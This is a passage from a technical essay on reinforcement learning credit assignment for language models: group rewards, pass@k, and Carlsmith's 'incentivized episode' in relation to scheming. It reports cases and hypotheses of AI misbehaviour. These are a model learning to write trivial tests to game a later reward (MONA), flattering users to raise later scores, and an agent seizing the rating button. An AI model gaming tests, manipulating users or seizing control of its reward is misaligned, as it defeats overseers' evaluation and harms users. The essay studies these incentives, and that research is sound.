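A trainer can also have a judge compare every pair of responses in a group of K, and reward each response with its win rate, the share of its K − 1 comparisons that it wins. A tie counts as half a win for each response. Each of the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons therefore adds one win to the group's total, and dividing that total by K − 1 shows that the win rates always sum to K/2.

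Let W(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from the policy. Then own(y) is W(y), and ext(y) must be K/2 − W(y), because whatever one sample gains the others lose. Apart from a constant,

own(y) + α · ext(y) = (1 − α) · W(y)

With α = 0, the policy learns to win comparisons. With RLOO it learns the same thing, but in steps K/(K − 1) times as large. GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation subtracts the mean, which is always ½, from every reward, so its average update is the same as for α = 0. In this tournament, a response can lower the others' win rates only by beating them, so the policy is rewarded only for what the developer already wanted.

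Team-GRPO correctly optimises the group's total reward, but it gives no update when the reward is a win rate, because the average win rate is ½ for every group and every policy. The supposedly spiteful method does work for win rates. The choice of α therefore has to depend on what the reward is for. A diversity bonus is meant to produce a good set of responses, while a win rate is used to find good individual ones.

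### Playing against a fixed opponent

The same issue arises in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which trains a policy directly on the results of comparisons. The method uses a preference model to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. MTPO later applied the same goal to whole conversations.

Their main argument for this goal is that people's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a population contains three equally large groups. One always prefers response 2 to response 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the last always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. Each response then beats one of the others and loses to the other, both by two to one. A reward model must give each response a single score. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, one response will score slightly higher,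 and a policy that maximises the score will always choose it. The Nash policy gives each response about a third of the time and changes only slightly when the group sizes change.

For each prompt, the policy writes a response y, and an opponent writes y′. Leaving out clipping and similar refinements, the update is

∇ log π(y | x) · ( P(y beats y′) − ½ − τ · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) )

where μ is the reference model and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The ½ is a baseline. Only the probability of y appears in the gradient, so the opponent's response affects the size of the update but receives none of its own.

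In self-play, the opponent is the policy itself, so the policy wins exactly half the time whatever it writes. If the trainer differentiated the win rate with respect to both players at once, the gradient would be zero. The trainer must therefore treat the opponent as fixed (α = 0) and let the policy improve against it. The opponent improves when the trainer refreshes it.

Methods use different opponents. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) uses the policy's previous version, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The algorithm in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws both responses independently from the current policy. Munos and colleagues prefer a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. Pure self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best reply to a player who favours rock is to favour paper,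 and the best reply to that is to favour scissors. Munos and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to the Nash policy of the game with the KL penalty.

Munos and colleagues tested these opponents on a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The policy that played against a mixture weighted mostly towards itself beat the self-play policy in 59% of comparisons and a policy trained by ordinary RLHF in 60%. Self-play and RLHF were about even. The policy that always played against the original supervised model beat that model 94% of the time but beat the RLHF policy only 15% of the time, so training against one weak opponent helped it much less. They say the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, because the methods rely on different preference and reward models and they did not tune each method separately.

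### Tournaments and several kinds of quality

Comparing every pair requires many more comparisons as groups grow; eight research reports make 28 pairs. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout tournament instead. In the simplest version, a judge compares the eight reports in pairs, the four winners meet in the next round, and so on until one is left. A report gets one point for each win. The trainer shuffles the reports and repeats the tournament several times, rescales the total points so that the group's highest total becomes 1 and its lowest becomes 0, and passes the results to GRPO.

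Each such tournament awards seven points (4 + 2 + 1), so their total is fixed, as it is for win rates. The rescaling has almost no effect on training when all the reports follow the required format, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation anyway.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write reports. On Deep Research Bench, their best tournament scored 55.1 after two passes through the data. Comparing every pair scored 50.6, and GRPO with separate rubric scores reached 41.2. The paper reports a 4.52-point gain over the strongest baseline, which is the lead over comparing every pair. GDPO, which handles separate rubric scores differently from GRPO, scored 50.7, slightly above comparing every pair, so good results don't seem to require direct comparisons.

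The tournament's advantage is also less certain than its best score suggests. The researchers tried ten tournament designs, and the scores ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 with no clear pattern. For instance, repeating the two-report tournament three times gave the best result after the first pass but the worst of the five two-report designs after the second. The ten designs averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above the score for comparing every pair. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged both the training tournaments and this evaluation, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

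Rewards of this kind also make progress hard to see. As the policy improves, each report is compared with stronger ones, so the average reward can stay flat. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate benchmark, not the training reward, to judge convergence.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a preference model scores each pair of responses on three dimensions, which roughly correspond to trade-offs such as helpfulness against verbosity or accuracy against fluency. On each dimension, the trainer averages how far a response beats the other seven in its group and divides by the standard deviation. It then adds the three results, using weights that depend on the prompt. If one response beats another by some amount, the other loses by the same amount, so the scores on each dimension sum to zero within the group.

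The separate scaling is meant to prevent a policy from earning more and more reward on one dimension, for instance by writing longer answers, while the others get worse. A monitor also checks whether the differences between responses have become concentrated on one dimension and, if so, lowers that dimension's weight.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following that corrects for answer length. Trained using GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size, it won 41.9% and gave longer answers. But the two runs differ in the preference model, the scaling and the monitor, so the 14.6-point gap doesn't show how much comparison within the group contributed. The preference model alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because SPPO scored lower with it (39.5%) than with the ordinary reward model (42.6%).

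### Success if any attempt is correct

With mathematics and programming problems, a user can often try several answers and keep one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Differentiating gives the update for training on pass@k directly:

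∇ pass@k = k · (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

Ordinary training uses ∇p alone. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 samples all fail. A correct response changes the group's result only when all the others fail.

For k = 4, the weight is about 2.9 when the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.004 at 90%. Training on pass@4 therefore gives the hardest of these problems about 730 times as much weight as the easiest. For any single problem, the average update still points in the direction of ∇p, so the policy becomes more likely to answer correctly, but the objective does not favour finding several different correct answers.

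A trainer can't obtain this update by giving every sample the group's pass@k result as its reward. All the rewards in a group would then be equal, and subtracting their mean would leave every advantage at 0. In the α formula, ext(y) is K − 1 times own(y) when all samples share one reward, so the leave-one-out value of α cancels the whole signal.

#### What each attempt adds

The solution is to compare the group's chance of success with and without each sample. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for groups larger than k. The trainer calculates the success rate over all sets of k samples that include a given response, then subtracts the rate over all sets of k that exclude it.

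Suppose there are four samples, one of which is correct, and the trainer wants to improve pass@2. Every pair that includes the correct response succeeds, and no pair without it does, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. A wrong response succeeds in one of its three possible pairs. The other three samples succeed in two of their three pairs, so the wrong response has an advantage of 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. Compared with RLOO, the results are:

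| Correct samples out of four | RLOO, correct | Pass@2, correct | RLOO, wrong | Pass@2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With RLOO, changing one sample from wrong to correct always raises its advantage by exactly 1, however many of the others succeed. With pass@2, the rise is 1 if all the others fail, but 0.67, 0.33 or 0 if one, two or three of them succeed. The other samples' success therefore reduces the incentive under pass@2, whereas under RLOO it only moves the baseline.

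When rewards are graded rather than right or wrong, the goal becomes maximizing the best score among k samples (max@k). A response's credit is the amount by which it beats the best of the others, or zero if it doesn't. Subtracting the average credit of the other samples, as ordinary leave-one-out does, goes wrong for the same reason as with the puppy names. Those credits already depend on the sample, because it was among the responses each of the others had to beat. Takashiro and colleagues recalculate the others' credits without the sample. On Llama-3.2-3B, this reduced gradient variance by 77% compared with an earlier estimator that didn't use such a baseline.

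#### What it costs to train for several attempts

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) introduced that earlier estimator in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. They trained two open models on mathematics problems with different values of k. Compared with ordinary training (k = 1), training for pass@8 lowered both models' success on the first attempt but raised their success within 16 attempts. For Llama 3.1-8B, first-attempt success on the test problems fell from 51.2% to 48.6%, while success within 16 attempts rose from 56.8% to 61.9%. For Gemma 2-9B, first-attempt success fell from 22.2% to 20.7%, while success within 16 attempts rose from 42.6% to 48.4%.

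The loss is unsurprising, since problems the policy already solves half the time get little weight. Walder and Karkhanis recommend starting with a large k and lowering it during training. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe another group's compromise, which mixes ordinary and pass@k advantages according to how often the policy currently solves the problem.

### The group as the unit of incentive

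Under all these rewards, the policy still writes each sample without seeing the others. The second Rex can change the first one's reward but not its text. When α isn't 0, that effect on the reward enters the second Rex's own update, so one has to look at the whole group, not just one response and its score, to tell what training encourages.

Redwood defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward. This fits the team case (α = +1) well, since all the samples share the group's total and so form one episode even though they are separate transcripts. With a negative α, the samples compete, and each one's reward rises when the others do worse.

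Carlsmith's incentivized episode doesn't get longer in either case, because a judge can compare the responses as soon as the policy has written them all. A policy trained this way may learn to vary its answers because varied samples earn more reward together, but training doesn't reward it for anything those answers cause later.

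## Whether separate turns can be rewarded for helping later ones

When developers split a chat into single-response training items, the prompt for turn two contains turn one. If the chat is an old recording, the current policy can't change that prompt. But if the current policy writes all the replies in the chat before a trainer splits it and scores each reply separately, the policy's first reply shapes the prompt for its second. For example, flattery at turn one might put the user in a generous mood, which would raise the score of the reply at turn two.

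When each turn is a separate training item, ordinary policy-gradient updates give the flattery no credit for raising the reward of later turns, even if the policy would earn more reward overall that way. This changes if the trainer selects whole chats, or whole models, by their total score.

### The cooperation game

Carlsmith explores the problem with a game in which a new day brings a new choice. The agent either takes +1 for itself (defection) or gives +10 to the next day's agent (cooperation). Developers have decided to call each day an episode. The reward on a given day depends on both days' choices:

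| Previous day's choice | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 11 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

In a chat, each turn takes the place of a day. Suppose the policy makes each choice half the time, independently of the day before. Cooperating then earns 5 on average and defecting earns 6. The trainer might subtract either of two baselines:

- **One baseline per prompt.** This is 10.5 after cooperation and 0.5 after defection. Cooperating always has an advantage of −0.5, and defecting has +0.5.
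- **One baseline for the whole batch.** This is 5.5. After cooperation, the advantages are +4.5 for cooperating and +5.5 for defecting. After defection, they are −5.5 and −4.5. The averages are again −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting.

Both baselines train the policy to defect. If a single parameter controls the probability of cooperating, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for cooperation and −0.5 for defection, so the average update is −0.25 a day with either baseline. Every update is −0.25 with a per-prompt baseline, whereas half are +2.25 and half are −2.75 with the batch baseline, so the drift towards defection takes longer to become apparent.

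A more cooperative policy has the same incentive to defect. If it cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 10p on average and defecting earns 10p + 1. Even a policy that cooperates 99% of the time, and earns almost 10 a day, learns to defect until it earns only 1 a day, because the update for each choice to cooperate doesn't include the gift of 10 that the choice produced.

This holds only if the trainer masks turn one when training on turn two. Otherwise, training on turn two's score would credit cooperation with the 10.

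#### Rewards that beat expectations

Carlsmith was unsure about this result. People with more experience of reinforcement learning had told him that its algorithms don't update towards whatever policy led to a good starting position. He compared them to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes. But he worried about an agent that can't tell whether its predecessor cooperated and whose training updates are proportional to how far the reward exceeds expectations. Such an agent gets much more reward than expected on days that follow cooperation, so he thought training might reinforce policies that lead to such days, at least initially.

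The calculation with the batch baseline covers this case, because 5.5 is the expected reward. The large positive surprise on a good day reinforces whichever action the agent takes that day, and it reinforces defecting (+5.5) more than cooperating (+4.5). The earlier choice that caused the surprise is updated using the earlier day's reward. The surprise could favour cooperation only if the agent cooperated more often on good days, which it can't do without some way to recognise them.

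A chat model can link its choices across turns because it reads its own earlier messages. Suppose it repeats its previous choice 90% of the time. In the long run, half of its choices still follow cooperation, but the average reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 for defecting. Cooperating looks far better if one compares only these averages.

The policy gradient still favours defecting. After cooperation, the gradient for the model's tendency to cooperate in that situation is +0.1 when it cooperates and −0.9 when it defects, so the rarer choice has a larger effect. With the batch baseline of 5.5, the average update is

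0.9 × 4.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 5.5 × 0.9 = −0.09

It is also −0.09 after defection. The baseline doesn't depend on the response once the prompt is fixed, so it cancels out on average, as with leave-one-out baselines.

If each rating updates only the sentence it scores, training doesn't give an agent an incentive to accept lower ratings now for a later gain. Carlsmith thinks people easily assume that it does. He cites, as a possible example, a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about people who rate each of an agent's sentences. Yudkowsky suggests that this gives the agent a long-term incentive to accept lower ratings now in order to seize the rating button later.

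### Keeping the best conversations

A policy that always cooperates earns 10 a day once the game is under way, and one that always defects earns 1. A trainer who runs many complete policies and keeps those with the highest totals will keep the cooperators, because the total includes the benefit of each gift as well as its cost.

The same reversal happens when a trainer selects conversations. In a chat of two turns, the possible totals are:

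| Turn one | Turn two | Score for turn one | Score for turn two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all four chats are equally common and the trainer keeps the better half, every remaining chat opens with cooperation. Fine-tuning on every model message in these chats teaches the policy to cooperate at turn one. At turn two, the remaining chats are evenly split between cooperation and defection, so the policy doesn't change there. If the trainer keeps only the best quarter, the policy also learns to defect at turn two, where there is no later turn to help.

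After selecting the chats, the trainer can split them into prompt-reply pairs and train on these with an ordinary supervised loss that contains no reward. The format looks the same as in single-response training, but the opening reply is in the dataset partly because of what followed it. Its incentivized episode is therefore the whole chat, as it would be with an explicit conversation-level reward. If the trainer used only the last reply from each chat, the opening reply would not be trained on directly.

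Selecting chats by the sum of the reward model's scores for their replies can also reward an opening reply for steering the user towards prompts whose arbitrary baseline score is high.

Strict selection can also favour luck. In the spreadsheet example, the policy at first guesses the user's program half the time and asks half the time. Correct guesses make up 30% of all chats and score 0.9, while answered questions make up 45% and score 0.8. If the trainer keeps the best 75% of chats, 60% of the resulting dataset opens with a question. If the trainer keeps only the best 30%, the dataset contains only correct guesses, and the policy learns to guess even though asking scores higher on average.

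Selection among finished models is usually a weaker influence. Carlsmith mentions "grad student descent", in which researchers try different learning algorithms and keep those that work best. He thinks this kind of pressure is small enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating the probability of scheming. His reasoning doesn't apply to filtered conversations, because the model receives gradient updates on every message the trainer keeps.

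Some developers deliberately give earlier attempts credit for later ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, which has an agent attempt the same task several times so that it can explore early and use what it learns later. The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

G_t^(n) = g_t^(n) + Σ_{m>n} γ^(m−n) · g_0^(m)

Here g_t^(n) is the return from the rest of the current attempt, g_0^(m) is the return from the whole of a later attempt m, and γ sets how much later attempts count. In the cooperation game, cooperating would give up 1 today and add 10γ through the next day's reward, so it would increase this return whenever γ is above 0.1. The paper calls each attempt an episode, but the incentivized episode covers the whole series of attempts.

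*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a set-up in which the environment resets between attempts but the full transcript stays in the model's context. This lets later attempts benefit from earlier ones, but whether the earlier ones are rewarded for helping depends on the return used in training.

### Experiments with small agents

The cooperation game is more than a thought experiment. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a version in which cooperating costs the agent 0.5 and raises its reward on the next step by 1:

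| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The agents could not see their previous choice. The researchers wanted learners that ignored the future, so an agent passed their test by defecting. The researchers had in mind recommendation systems, which can raise their measured accuracy by changing users' interests or driving away users who are hard to predict.

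The basic agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0, so only the current step's reward counted. The agent almost always learned to defect, as the calculation predicts.

#### Selection among learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of agents with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. The agents' own updates still did not take the future into account. Yet in populations of 100 or 1,000, the agents often cooperated, especially when T was small. A smaller T makes selection more frequent, and a larger population is more likely to contain unusually cooperative agents to copy.

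Cooperation appeared even when T was 1 and selection used only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward reflects that earlier cooperation. In a population of cooperators, a new defector earns 0.5 on its first step, and selection copies it. On the next step it earns −0.5 because of its earlier defection, while the remaining cooperators still earn 0.

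To test whether a longer horizon alone could produce cooperation, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE process that maximised the sum of rewards over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

#### Q-learning and correlated choices

Correlation between past and present choices can also produce cooperation without selection. The Q-learning agent ignored future rewards and kept an average of the rewards it had received for each action. It chose the action with the higher average, except for the 10% of the time when it acted at random. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time, and this persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

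A plausible explanation is that the agent's choices keep the two averages close together. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and raises the average for defection. Once the agent switches to defecting, repeated defections earn −0.5 each and lower that average again. Cooperation's average changes little in the meantime, because the agent seldom tries it. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed around −0.07.

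This result depended on an artificial starting point. The researchers gave the agent a made-up memory of a defection that had earned −0.5, and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that an agent that ignores future rewards won't necessarily defect, but it is weak evidence that cooperation would often emerge by accident.

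Averaging the rewards for each action mixes the action's effect with the effect of the situations in which the agent takes it, as in the comparison of 9 with 2 above. But on average, the policy gradient removes the effect of the situation.

#### Separating agents from their own past

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem with "context swapping", which moves learners between copies of the game so that each inherits another learner's previous choice. Cooperation fell close to the level of the basic agents in most conditions, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. Training a chat model on conversations that another model opened works the same way, because the current policy can't benefit from its own opening.

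Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service, where each article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Adding population-based training with 20 learners made its predictions improve faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only once accuracy rose above 60%, and swapping did little to reduce it. Because the researchers had built the effect of articles on users into the simulation, the relevant finding is that population-based training strengthened it.

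### The closest test on language models

Nobody seems to have published results for the cooperation game with a large language model trained in these different ways. The nearest equivalent is the MONA programming task, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then a program. Its prompt for the program included the tests, much as the prompt for turn two includes turn one. The model learned to write trivial tests, which made the second step easy, only when later rewards counted towards the first step. This supports the calculation with evidence from a much larger model.

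Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent updated one step at a time has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them until the episode ends.

The researchers caution that removing the incentive doesn't rule out the behaviour. If developers give a model a certain character, it may carry out a multi-turn plan that its reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage. They also found that multi-step hacking can return under one-step updates when the overseer's approval depends on the outcome of the action. The same could happen in a chat if a rater waits to see turn two before scoring turn one.

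This experiment compared ways of crediting actions; it did not select among whole models. The evidence that such selection can undo short-sighted training still comes from much smaller agents.

### Is the incentivized episode a confused idea?

A reader made a broader objection in a long comment on Carlsmith's text on LessWrong, an online forum. The reader called the incentivized episode "confused", objecting to Carlsmith's description of it as a period beyond which, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about consequences. The comment had no reply as of September 2025.

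The reader mainly argues that a definition can specify which events cause the updates, but not which goals the updates encourage. If developers could read a model's goals from its internal activity, they could reward signs that it cared about the distant future. Every event that affected the update would happen during training, yet the developers would be training directly for a long-term goal. The reader proposes calling the period the "incentivizing episode" instead.

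This point still holds, and Carlsmith partly accepts it when he grants that immediate rewards for pursuing long-term profit can directly pressure a model towards a long-term goal. This conflicts with his description of the episode as the limit of what training directly pressures the model to care about. His other description, which defines the episode by the consequences that causally affect the gradients, avoids the conflict because it does not describe the resulting goals.

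Carlsmith's definition of an episode works if it covers only consequences that affect the action's own update, including any selection that decides whether the trainer uses that action at all. One can then work out an episode's length from the algorithm. If any effect on any later update counted, the reader could be right that no period shorter than the whole of training meets the definition. In the cooperation game, for example, cooperating today raises tomorrow's reward, which can change tomorrow's update to the same policy. But tomorrow's update doesn't credit today's choice, and the policy learns to defect.

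The reader's remaining argument is that it doesn't matter whether training favours a long-term goal directly or indirectly. Keeping a number small also keeps its square small, even if one manipulates only the number. Similarly, rewarding good performance within an episode could make a longer-term goal more likely, if models with such goals tend to perform well. This is possible, and Carlsmith suggests that a long-term goal might earn more reward because it is simpler and frees the model's capacity for other work. The reader is unsure how often training would favour longer-term goals this way, apart from cases where they are simpler or more common.

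The difference between direct and indirect training pressure still matters when long-term and within-episode goals recommend different actions. For example, if an agent gives up 1 unit of reward today to help tomorrow's agent, separate daily updates train it to stop. Even if long-term goals correlate with good performance, that correlation doesn't preserve such a goal once acting on it lowers reward within the episode. But an agent can keep the goal without losing reward if it never faces this choice, or if it takes the reward for now because it expects to help more later.
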